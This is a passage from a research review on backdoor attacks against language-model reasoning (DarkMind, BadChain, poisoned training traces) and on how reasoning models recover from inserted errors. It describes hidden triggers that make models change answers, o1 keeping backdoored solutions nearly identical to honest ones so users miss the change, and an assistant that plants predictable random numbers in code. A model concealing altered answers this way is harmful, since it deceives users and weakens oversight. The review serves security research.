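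Two of Llama 3's results on MATH are reasons for caution about the scoring. Llama 3 solves 21.8% of these problems, so it is wrong on 78%, yet a rule that counts any wrong answer as a success reportedly succeeded only 50.4% of the time. That is possible only if the attacked problems were easier than those used to measure accuracy, or if the scoring differed from the stated definition. The multiplication rule succeeded 54.2% of the time, more than double Llama 3's clean accuracy. The scoring probably accepted the model's own result times the factor, even when that result was wrong, so the mathematics figures do not strictly measure how often the model gave the target answer.

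The attack may also have more chances to succeed in solutions with more steps. Guo and colleagues tracked the harder mathematics trigger in GPT-4o's solutions to 125 GSM8K problems. When the trigger appeared in the first or second step, GPT-4o applied the rule in 23 of 46 cases. From the third step on, it did so in 52 of 56. It often applied the rule in one step but not in another, and a single altered step can make the final answer wrong. However, these counts are small and come from a model that writes short solutions.

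### BadChain with a single example

Guo and colleagues also compared DarkMind with BadChain, but gave BadChain only one worked example. BadChain's success rate on mathematics and commonsense questions was about 10%, compared with 97% in the original study of GPT-4. DarkMind reached 96% with the same trigger phrase and no examples. Two older attacks in the comparison reached 3%.

BadChain's low figure is due more to the prompt than to the models. Xiang and colleagues had used four to eight examples, usually including some clean ones. A single poisoned example gives a model little evidence that the extra step is a general rule, and no contrast to show when the rule applies. Newer models are still vulnerable, since Liu and colleagues got an 88.0% success rate on ASDiv against GPT-4o with a fuller set of examples.

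A second comparison used a common word in the user's question as the trigger. On StrategyQA with GPT-4o, DarkMind succeeded 93% of the time and BadChain 52%. Adding one or three examples to DarkMind changed GPT-4o's results by only about one point on average, and Llama 3's by three to four.

BadChain therefore needs a model that can infer a rule from a few examples, while DarkMind needs one that can follow a rule it is given. Both abilities tend to improve as models do, but following a given rule is much closer to what developers deliberately train for.

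### Instruction following as a rival explanation

Models are supposed to obey the system prompt. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that a model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that require refusal or extra caution. DarkMind may therefore measure how well a model follows a complicated instruction rather than whether it fails to notice faulty reasoning.

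A summary of o1's thinking, published by Guo and colleagues, supports this reading. Asked whether flying fish have good eyesight, o1 first prepared a solution saying that their eyesight was excellent, considered whether the trigger was present, and then planned a second version in which their eyesight was poor. It had the right answer and replaced it as instructed, so it doesn't seem to have been misled by a faulty reasoning step. This is one example, though, and the prompt had explicitly asked for an honest version and a modified one.

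The prompt in that test also told the model to keep the modified solution close to the honest one, which would make the change harder for a user to spot. With the most effective version of this instruction, o1's two solutions were 99.6% similar on average. GPT-3.5 often failed to meet the constraints, so better reasoning helped with the concealment as well as with the attack.

If DarkMind mainly tests obedience, its results should resemble those of ordinary instruction-following tests, and to some extent they do. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark of simple requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Compliance rose from 49.0% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model to 85.6% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Long reasoning did not raise it further. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without extended thinking and 90.2% with it, while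 DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and its long-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 83.3%. DarkMind's results also rise steeply among ordinary models and then change much less, though in that test the reasoning model, o1, did slightly better than GPT-4o.

How often models obey an instruction also depends on which part of the output it applies to. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open long-reasoning models instructions such as "use a certain language" or "avoid commas". The models complied 57.3% of the time when the instruction applied to the visible answer, but only 15.6% when it applied to the reasoning trace. Kwon and colleagues left out o1 and other closed models because their APIs do not provide the traces.

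That restriction matters for DarkMind too. The steps that users and researchers can see from o1 are part of its answer, which it writes after the hidden trace. The hidden rule could take effect in the answer even if most of the trace remained sound, as in the flying-fish example. The o1 results are therefore weak evidence about whether a faulty step inside a long trace would survive the model's checks.

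A low success rate on another long-reasoning model would not necessarily indicate self-correction either, because a model that often ignores instructions would sometimes ignore DarkMind's rule without noticing anything wrong with it. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested long-reasoning models on mathematics problems with added instructions. The best model fully complied only 50.71% of the time, and larger models were not consistently better.

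Capable models can recognise such a rule when asked to judge it. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to audit DarkMind's instructions for backdoors, and it missed them in only 20% of runs. They also adapted DarkMind to coding tasks on four recent models, placing the trigger in the user's input, and its average success rate ranged from 14% to 58%, depending on the task. The audit suggests that a model may obey a hidden rule even when it is able to recognise what the rule does. A platform could use a strong model to screen instructions before publishing a chatbot, even if the same model would follow them once deployed.

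The objection changes what DarkMind shows about reasoning, but it doesn't make the attack less dangerous, because a false answer harms the user even if the model was following instructions. In one test, Guo and colleagues built a programming assistant on GPT-4o that replaced a secure random-number generator with a predictable one. The code still worked, so the user would have had little reason to suspect it. GPT-4o recognised the trigger with a score of 98.0%.

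However, planting the step in the system prompt is a poor way to test self-correction, because a model that discarded the step would be violating its developer's instructions. A clearer test would use a faulty step that the model has no reason to keep.

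## Errors inserted into a model's own reasoning: which models recover

Von Recum and colleagues altered models' own correct reasoning traces to include faulty steps. Nothing in the prompt or training gave the models a reason to keep those steps. The test involved no trigger, so its results are evidence about how models correct errors rather than how readily they take up a backdoor.

All nine models were open long-reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Five of these (four versions of Qwen and one of Llama) were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The others were Llama-Nemotron-8B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B. There were 600 problems from mathematics olympiads, 231 from science and 326 from logic.

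Von Recum and colleagues interrupted each trace in seven ways, at five points from 10% to 90% of its length. Two interruptions were harmless: a correct next step written by another model, and a paraphrase of the whole trace so far. Two added noise, one by scattering random characters through the latest step and the other by replacing that step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three could mislead the model: a plausible but wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a train of thought on an unrelated topic.

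The experiment produced eight continuations from each altered trace, for a total of about 2.9 million. The main measure, majority robustness, is the share of altered traces with at least five correct continuations out of eight.

### Recovery from a single interruption

The table shows majority robustness, in percent, on mathematics problems when the reasoning was interrupted at the 10% point, where most models did worst. "R1" marks the five models that imitate DeepSeek-R1.

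| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Invented fact | Wikipedia text | Unrelated opening | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 1.5B | 85.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 97.4 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 86.3 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 93.3 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 77.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 84.0 | 80.4 |
| R1 Qwen 14B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 91.8 | 81.3 |
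| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 91.9 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 91.3 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 98.8 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 83.2 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 93.2 | 48.7 | 99.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 84.7 | 96.6 | 99.1 |

Every model except the smallest recovered from a wrong step more than 90% of the time. Among the four Qwen models, nearly all the improvement in recovery came between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

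The correct-step column is a useful baseline because the model had nothing to correct. Relative to that baseline, a wrong step lowered no model's score by more than 3.5 points, and an invented fact lowered none by more than 2.2. The 1.5B model failed on about 15% of problems even after a correct step. All nine models had already solved every problem in the test, but a model that solves a problem once will not necessarily solve it in five of the next eight attempts. Most of the 1.5B model's failures on these problems are therefore due to ordinary unreliability rather than an inability to reject errors.

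The same baseline helps explain why early interruptions seem more harmful. The 1.5B model's recovery from a wrong step rose from 81.6% at the 10% point to 93.3% at the 90% point, but its score after a correct step also rose, from 85.1% to 96.2%. An early interruption leaves more of the problem to solve, and so more chances to make a mistake.

The choice of problems also favours the larger models. If a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve a problem, a 32-billion-parameter model can easily redo any step it doubts. A wrong step should be harder to recognise in problems near the limit of a model's ability, but the experiment included no such problems for the strongest models.

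Irrelevant text harmed even strong models more than errors did. EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered from fewer than half of the unrelated openings inserted early in its reasoning, and QwQ-32B's score with inserted Wikipedia text fell to 76.5% when the text came near the end of the trace. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) and *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) also found that stronger or larger models are often easier to distract (see the next section).

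### Repeated errors and a change of model

A backdoor might lead a model to repeat its planted step after rejecting it. In the test closest to this situation, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps into traces on logic problems, with one paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. After five wrong steps, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still answered 99.1% of the problems correctly, and neither fell below 98.8% at any point. The 7B Qwen model dropped from 94.2% after one wrong step to 84.9% after five, and the 1.5B model from 63.4% to 45.6%. Repeated errors thus revealed a difference between small and large models that was mostly not visible with single errors in mathematics.

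In a further test, one model began a reasoning trace and another continued it after an interruption at the 30% point. The table gives majority robustness in percent.

| Model that continued the trace | Begun by R1 Qwen 1.5B | Begun by R1 Llama 8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Recovery depended almost entirely on which model continued the reasoning. QwQ-32B could recover from a trace begun by the weakest model, but a good start from QwQ-32B raised the weakest model's score by only about two points.

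However, all three models write long traces in a similar style, which may have made the switch easier. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the first 100 tokens of solutions to GSM8K problems. QwQ Preview, an earlier version of QwQ, reached the right answer 66.4% of the time when it continued its own altered text, but 24.0% when it continued text from a different model. It seemed to check its work only when the preceding text was in a familiar style. DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well in both cases, at 89.3% and 87.0%.

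### Doubt as a recovery mechanism

After an interruption, long-reasoning models often write something like "wait" or "let me check". Von Recum and colleagues measured this by having a language model judge whether each of the next 20 sentences suggested that the earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. The rise was smallest when the interruption was a correct step, and larger models showed the rise more consistently.

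Doubt was only slightly more common in traces that went on to reach the right answer, which is weak evidence that doubt causes recovery. A better test is to paraphrase the trace in a more confident style. This reduced the share of doubtful sentences in the trace to 6.8%, and the share in the model's continuation was similar, at 7.6%. Early paraphrasing also lowered accuracy by 6 to 19 points in the five R1 models and Llama-Nemotron, compared with inserting a correct step.

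Details lost in the paraphrase could explain some of that loss, but the results suggest they aren't the main cause. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated 93 of 100 paraphrased mathematics traces equivalent to the originals, so a few did change in content. A paraphrase near the end rewrites almost the whole trace and so should lose more detail than one near the beginning, but it did much less harm. R1 Qwen 14B scored 96.9% after a late paraphrase and 81.3% after an early one. However, the late paraphrase also left the model less work to do, which could explain part of the difference.

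The paraphrase hardly affected QwQ-32B, EXAONE-Deep-32B or Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ-32B's traces became 44% shorter on average after a paraphrase, but it solved about 99% of the mathematics problems. Visible doubt therefore seems to matter less for the most robust models, at least on problems they find easy.

Von Recum and colleagues also tried to induce doubt directly by adding "Wait" after each interruption in the logic problems. This helped most after an unrelated opening, raising recovery by 20.5 points at the 10% mark and by 6.7 points at the 90% mark. After a wrong step, the gain was less than one point wherever the interruption came. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement.

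*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The 14 models without long-reasoning training often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own answer. On average, they were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own answer. Adding "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of this gap.

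The effect is especially clear in Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without long reasoning. With long reasoning off, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own text. Adding "Wait" raised that to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% with long reasoning on. The model was evidently able to correct most of the errors but rarely did so without the added word. Every test item contained an error, so these figures don't show how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct step.

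Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In four common collections used to train ordinary chatbots, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", whereas in two large collections of reasoning traces it contains between 30 and 170. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though most of the test problems involved mathematics and almost none of the traces did.

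Self-correction is partly a habit that a model can lack even when it reasons well. Silver and colleagues' results fit this view. Gemma 2 27B solved 90.8% of GSM8K problems without interference but only 12.1% after the researchers altered its solution. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 96.4% and 43.1%. DeepSeek-R1 had the same accuracy as the Llama model without interference but recovered about twice as often. Lacking this habit may help explain why GPT-4, a strong reasoner without long-reasoning training, followed BadChain's planted steps so reliably.

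Recovery also takes extra tokens. After a wrong step, traces grew by 9% to 32% for eight of the nine models, not counting the inserted text. A correct step from another model also lengthened most traces, so the error itself accounted for 3 to 18 percentage points of the growth. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces grew about fivefold after either a wrong or a correct step. Inserted Wikipedia text lengthened nearly every model's traces much more than a wrong step did, and QwQ-32B's by 167%, even though it contained no errors to correct.

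### Right answers after uncorrected errors

A model can also recover without expressing any doubt. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the traces of three R1 models and Qwen3-4B. In one trace, the mistake 3 + 4 = 6 led to a conclusion of 20 dollars, but the model then gave the correct answer, 18 dollars.

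The R1 models usually gave the right answer without correcting the inserted error in their reasoning trace. On GSM8K problems, they did so in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected errors more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on a set of competition problems.

Phan and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the answers or had ignored the trace and solved the problem again. The pattern persisted on newly written problems, which the models could not have memorised, and when the question was hidden while the model wrote its answer, leaving it only the faulty trace. The researchers conclude that the models detect the error internally without mentioning it.

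A model can reach a correct final answer without correcting an error in its trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes models that correct a changed step, models that carry it forward and models that bypass it. For example, if someone changes "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 7 = 12" in a trace, a model that bypasses the change continues with 8 without correcting the step. Majority robustness counts both bypassing and correction as recovery. The distinction matters for anyone who monitors traces for backdoors, because a trace may look compromised even when the user receives a correct answer.

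### Finding an error and recovering from it

Von Recum and colleagues used the BIG-Bench Mistake benchmark to test whether models could find the first mistake in a faulty chain of reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-4, o3, and two versions of one Qwen3 model, one with long-reasoning training and one without.

| Task | GPT-4 | o3 | Qwen3-30B, ordinary | Qwen3-30B, long reasoning |
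|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 88.7 | 15.2 | 38.1 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 82.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 91.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 92.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 64.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 |

GPT-4 averages 40% and o3 averages 84%, even though only GPT-4 had worked examples in its prompt. The two models differ in much more than long reasoning, so the Qwen3 pair is a fairer comparison. Long-reasoning training greatly improved the Qwen3 model's results on brackets and sorting but barely improved them on arithmetic, the task most like spotting an unjustified multiplication.

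Models could also recover from errors that they were poor at finding. R1 Qwen 14B located the first mistake in only 30.1% of the logical-deduction chains, yet it answered 98.4% of the logic problems correctly after a wrong step. Llama-Nemotron-8B found 26.8% of the arithmetic mistakes but recovered from about 99% of the wrong steps in mathematics. The two abilities were tested on different problems, and locating the exact step is a stricter requirement than recovering. Still, a model can evidently recover by redoing part of the work without identifying the error.

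### False calculations, changed units and expert claims

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested a wider range of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model the beginning of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem, once intact and once altered, and compared how often it finished correctly. One alteration made a calculation false. Another changed the units, for instance from minutes to seconds, while keeping the quantity the same. A third left the correct calculation in place but added that the problem's author believed a different result.

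The first two numeric columns show accuracy, in percent, after an intact beginning and after a false calculation. The last two show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the other alterations.

| Model | Intact | False calculation | Changed units | Expert claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | −33 | −7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 | −11 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 | −7 | −17 |
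| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 | −6 | −2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 | −20 | +2 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 89 | −1 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 | −8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98 | 92 | −6 | −2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 94 | −5 | +2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 95 | −3 | −1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99 | 96 | −7 | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 | −3 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 | −2 | +1 |

The two smallest models lost 56 to 58 points of accuracy when a false calculation was inserted, while most of the large ones lost fewer than 10. Models that did equally well on intact solutions could still differ in how much they lost. Ministral 8B finished 98% of the intact solutions correctly, about as many as GPT-5.2, but a false calculation lowered its accuracy by 29 points, compared with 7 for GPT-5.2. Each alteration was tested on only 100 problems, so the differences among the large models mean little.

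Aravindan and Kejriwal estimate that, with ten times as many parameters, the share of accuracy a model retains is higher by 0.19 for false calculations, 0.07 for changed units and 0.03 for expert claims. These estimates are rough because they rely on guesses about the size of the closed models. Expert claims left little room for improvement, since most small models already resisted them well.

The results for changed units may be the most relevant to backdoors, because a planted step, like a changed unit, can fail to fit the question even when the arithmetic is correct. In the shop example, 120 times 2.1 is 252, but nothing in the problem calls for the multiplication. Larger models gained less protection against changed units, though many of the questions did not specify a unit, so the scoring may have marked some reasonable answers wrong.

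### Errors from outside and errors of the model's own

The models in *Fragile Thoughts* were checking a solution from the dataset, and several of their replies refer to it as "the partial solution". Tsui's results suggest that models correct errors in text they didn't write more readily than errors in their own, so the *Fragile Thoughts* scores may overstate how well models correct themselves.

The errors in the trace-editing experiments also came from outside the model, although they appeared in its own trace. Von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the models' doubt rose somewhat even when the step Qwen wrote was correct. Part of their caution may therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar writing. Silver and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their experiment and say it may have made recovery artificially easy.

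Models recover much less often from their own mistakes than from inserted ones. When Phan and colleagues left the traces unaltered, the R1 models gave the right final answer in only about 7% to 11% of the GSM8K cases where their reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion. With inserted mistakes, they gave the right answer more than half the time. The comparison is uneven because a mistake that remains at the end of an unaltered trace is one the model has already failed to catch, often on a harder problem.

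A model with a trained-in backdoor would write the planted step itself, in its usual style, so the step would lack the unfamiliarity that may have helped these models recover. Foerster and colleagues' poisoned models are closer to this case because they learned their diversions in training.

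## Irrelevant and misleading openings: where larger models recover less

In most of von Recum and colleagues' tests, the model had begun the problem correctly before an error appeared, so it had sound work to return to. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead put unhelpful text at the very start of the reasoning trace and let the model continue from there. With some kinds of text, larger models recovered less often than smaller ones.

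Yang and colleagues used four kinds of unhelpful thought. Uninformative thoughts ramble without mentioning the problem, and the researchers wrote 15 of these by hand. Irrelevant thoughts solve a different question. Misdirecting thoughts solve a slightly altered version of the question, which in the shop example might mean 6 pens to a box instead of 5. Incorrect thoughts address the right question but get the wrong answer. All but the handwritten thoughts came from models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts to 10%, 33% and 66% of their length.

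The main tests used five of the R1 imitators, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 2,064 mathematics, science and programming questions. Some tests also used three sizes each of s1.1, which learned long reasoning through fine-tuning, and EXAONE Deep, which learned it through reinforcement learning.

### Recognising a bad thought without dropping it

Yang and colleagues first showed each model a question and a thought and asked whether the thought was helpful. Most models recognised uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts. Larger models did better, with nearly perfect scores on irrelevant thoughts. The models found incorrect thoughts much harder to judge, and were worse at spotting a faulty solution than at solving the same question themselves.

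This ability did not carry over when the trace began with the same thoughts. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its normal accuracy.

The recognition test was easier partly because it pointed to the possible fault. For irrelevant thoughts, models were asked whether the thought had solved the given question or a different one. A model continuing its own trace has to check for this without being asked, and a general reminder doesn't seem to be enough. Warning models in the prompt that their earlier thoughts might contain mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points.

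The researchers also read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70B model after short irrelevant openings. In 28 of the failures, the model carried on with the irrelevant topic. It questioned its reasoning at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but only to check some detail of the wrong problem. Expressing doubt is therefore little help when the model is only checking details of the wrong problem. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when it wrote its answer, and in the other five it got the answer right by chance.

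Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. Accuracy rose by only 2 to 13 points for the other kinds of thought.

### The same error from a user and from the model

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench puts the same error in either the user's message or the model's own answer, which more cleanly separates the ability to correct errors from the use of that ability. It has three parts: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3; 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake; and 448 solutions with real mistakes made by language models. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the 14 models tested without long reasoning.

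| Questions | Error in the model's answer | Same, with "Wait" added | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| GSM8K | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| Real model mistakes | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

Qwen3-32B with long reasoning switched off corrected only 0.4% of the trivial errors in its own answers. Lack of knowledge can hardly explain failures on such easy questions. "Wait" helped the models correct themselves, and "But" and "However" did too, though less.

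Larger models did not reliably do better. On the GSM8K questions, accuracy after an error in the model's own answer was 1.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 27.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. But the Qwen3 models, with long reasoning off, scored 9.2% at 14 billion parameters, 5.0% at 32 billion and 7.3% at 235 billion.

Tsui also looked for the cause by comparing the internal activity of two of the smaller models when the same error appeared in the user's turn and in the model's own turn. The comparison gave a pattern that reflects whose turn the error is in. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activity towards the pattern for user errors raised its accuracy on its own GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly changed this pattern, so "Wait" probably works in some other way.

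The blind spot is probably much smaller for mistakes that a model makes itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest as errors. A planted step is arguably closer to the inserted errors, because a capable model could often recognise it as wrong if someone else had written it.

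### Short irrelevant openings and model size

When Yang and colleagues cut irrelevant thoughts to a tenth of their length, the smallest model trained to imitate R1 scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In the s1.1 and EXAONE Deep families, larger models also did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse. The trend was weaker for longer excerpts, and model size made little difference when the irrelevant thoughts were complete. The trend also held for harmful requests, where the smallest model in each family was the least distracted.

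Yang and colleagues kept questions that some models could not solve. This should have favoured the larger models, which solved more of the questions without interference, so the choice of questions can't explain this result. As a share of normal accuracy, the larger models' disadvantage was therefore even greater than in the raw scores.

Li and Goyal reported exact figures by model size and also varied where the insertion came. They used 200 mathematics problems that all 15 of their models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. They took the first fifth of a trace that each model had written for another problem and inserted it into that model's correct trace. The table shows the recovery rates, in percent, of models in two families, by how much of their own trace came before the insertion.

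| Model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 1.5B | 44.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 48.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 21.0 | 70.5 | 78.5 | 90.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 97.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.5 | 74.5 | 88.5 | 81.0 | 82.5 |

In the R1 Qwen family, the largest model recovered worst when the irrelevant text came first, but best when it came after 60% or 80% of the trace. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model recovered best throughout. It led the 32B model by 64.5 points when the text came first and by 10 to 25 points when it came later.

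The Qwen3 models differ in training as well as size. The 32B model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the two smaller ones learned from the output of larger Qwen3 models. All three R1 Qwen models learned from DeepSeek-R1, so they give a fairer comparison of sizes.

Training can matter more than size. The five 32-billion-parameter models recovered between 29.3% and 79.7% of the time, averaged over the five insertion points. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest benchmark accuracy of all 15 models but recovered only 33.4% of the time. R1 Qwen 1.5B recovered 60.6% of the time, while two models made by giving it further reinforcement learning recovered 82.4% and 88.0% of the time.

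### Why the results conflict

The next table compares these experiments with two in which recovery generally improved with size.

| Experiment | Inserted text | Model's own work before it | Problems kept | Recovery in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Recum and colleagues, wrong step | One false step | 10% to 90% of a correct trace | Those every model solved | Better |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | A partial solution with a false calculation | None | A random sample | Better |
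| Yang and colleagues, short irrelevant thought | A tenth of a trace for another question | None | All | Often worse |
| Li and Goyal | A fifth of a trace for another problem | 0% to 80% of a correct trace | Those every model solved | Often worse at the start, mixed later |

The best-supported explanation for why larger models recover less here is the kind of text inserted. Aravindan and Kejriwal's models also had no work of their own to return to, yet the larger ones coped better with false calculations. Yang and colleagues report that larger models recover less from irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts, but they don't report this trend for incorrect ones. Tsui's results also support this explanation. After an error in their own GSM8K answers, R1 Llama 8B reached the right result 59.9% of the time and R1 Llama 70B 91.6%. The same 70B model often followed irrelevant openings in Yang and colleagues'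 tests.

Von Recum and colleagues' data contain a similar pattern. The table below shows their results on logic problems when the interruption came a tenth of the way through the trace.

| Model | After a correct step (%) | After an unrelated opening (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 1.5B | 64.6 | 55.8 | −8.8 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 95.4 | 89.5 | −5.9 |
| R1 Qwen 14B | 99.3 | 64.8 | −34.5 |
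| R1 Qwen 32B | 99.6 | 86.1 | −13.5 |

The two larger models lost more than the two smaller ones, although the 32B model still recovered more often than the 1.5B model. The same was true on mathematics problems, but the losses were smaller. The studies therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. Larger models are generally better at recovering from errors about the problem at hand, but they can be easier to lead onto another topic.

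Li and Goyal's results show that the timing of the insertion also matters, but when the insertion comes early, the model has usually written little or nothing itself. Von Recum and colleagues criticise Yang and colleagues' design for this, calling it less realistic and closer to an attack through the prompt. To separate these two factors, Li and Goyal repeated their test but kept the first paragraph of the model's own trace, which usually restates the question. Recovery from the earliest insertion rose from 21.0% to 74.5% for R1 Qwen 32B and from 32.5% to 75.0% for Qwen3 32B.

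The restated question may not fully explain that result, because something else in the repeat test probably changed too. At the later insertion points, the model's first paragraph was already in the trace, yet scores there also changed. For example, R1 Qwen 1.5B's recovery at the 20% point rose from 66.0% to 94.0%. The smaller models in both families also still recovered from the earliest insertion more often than the 32B models did.

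Li and Goyal's other checks rule out two simpler explanations. They gave each model a separate set of problems, including some that it solved only part of the time, and the 32B models again did worst after the earliest insertion. They also tried irrelevant text from other models, which changed average recovery by less than five points for 14 of the 15 models. The distraction therefore depends little on whether the writing style is familiar to the model.

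It is not yet known why larger models are more prone to follow a short irrelevant opening. Yang and colleagues suggest that such openings are too far from what these models would normally write. Another possibility is that larger models are better at continuing whatever text comes before, as GPT-4 was better at continuing BadChain's pattern. Neither idea explains why reinforcement learning made some models so much harder to distract.

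Large long-reasoning models usually recover when an error concerns the right problem and comes after sound work. A backdoor that adds an unjustified multiplication at the end of a solution creates this kind of error. One that makes the model solve a different problem is more like an irrelevant opening, so greater size may offer less protection against it.

### Wrong openings that the model wrote itself

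Other researchers have studied bad openings taken from a model's own failed attempts. These are closer to a trained-in backdoor because the model wrote them. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the term "Prefix Dominance Trap" for the difficulty of recovering from a short, flawed opening. On a set of competition problems, such openings lowered R1 Qwen 14B's accuracy by about 20 points. Letting several attempts at a problem draw on one another's reasoning reduced the loss to about 8 points.

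*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that models often use their later reasoning to justify an early mistake. Its remedy is to cut off the trace just before the mistake and have the model redo the step. More reasoning after the mistake may not help if the mistake still shapes it.

Training can also improve recovery. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains the model to continue from the beginnings of failed attempts, so that it practises recovering from early errors. Li and Goyal found that training only on examples of correct reasoning does not guarantee this skill. Small models that learned only from AM-Thinking-32B's correct traces were still worse at recovering than those taught by QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, although their benchmark scores were similar. Later reinforcement learning closed the gap.

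## Poisoned reasoning traces in training data: why the answers mostly stayed correct

In the trace-editing experiments, researchers inserted bad reasoning while the model was working. Foerster and colleagues instead trained a model to produce it. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples from s1, a method for teaching long reasoning with little data, plus up to 210 poisoned examples in which only the reasoning trace was wrong.

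A poisoned trace contains a few sentences of unfinished work on the question, a claim that the problem is equivalent to a different one, and a solution to that other problem. In the shop example, the trace might begin with the 12 boxes of pens, followed by a claim that the question comes down to the shop's rent and a calculation of the rent. The training example would still end with 120 dollars. The trigger was the problem itself, however it was worded.

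The main set had four problems. The first asked for the last three digits of a factorial, and the other three asked for the last three digits of a product of Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers. Some poisoned examples linked the first problem to the second, others the second to the third, and others the third to the fourth. Foerster and colleagues hoped that the model would join these links, so that no single example would reveal the whole route. The model followed single links far more often than it joined them. At every level of poisoning, it followed two links in a row in at most 9% of tests on any problem, and all three in at most 3%.

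### The gap between traces and answers

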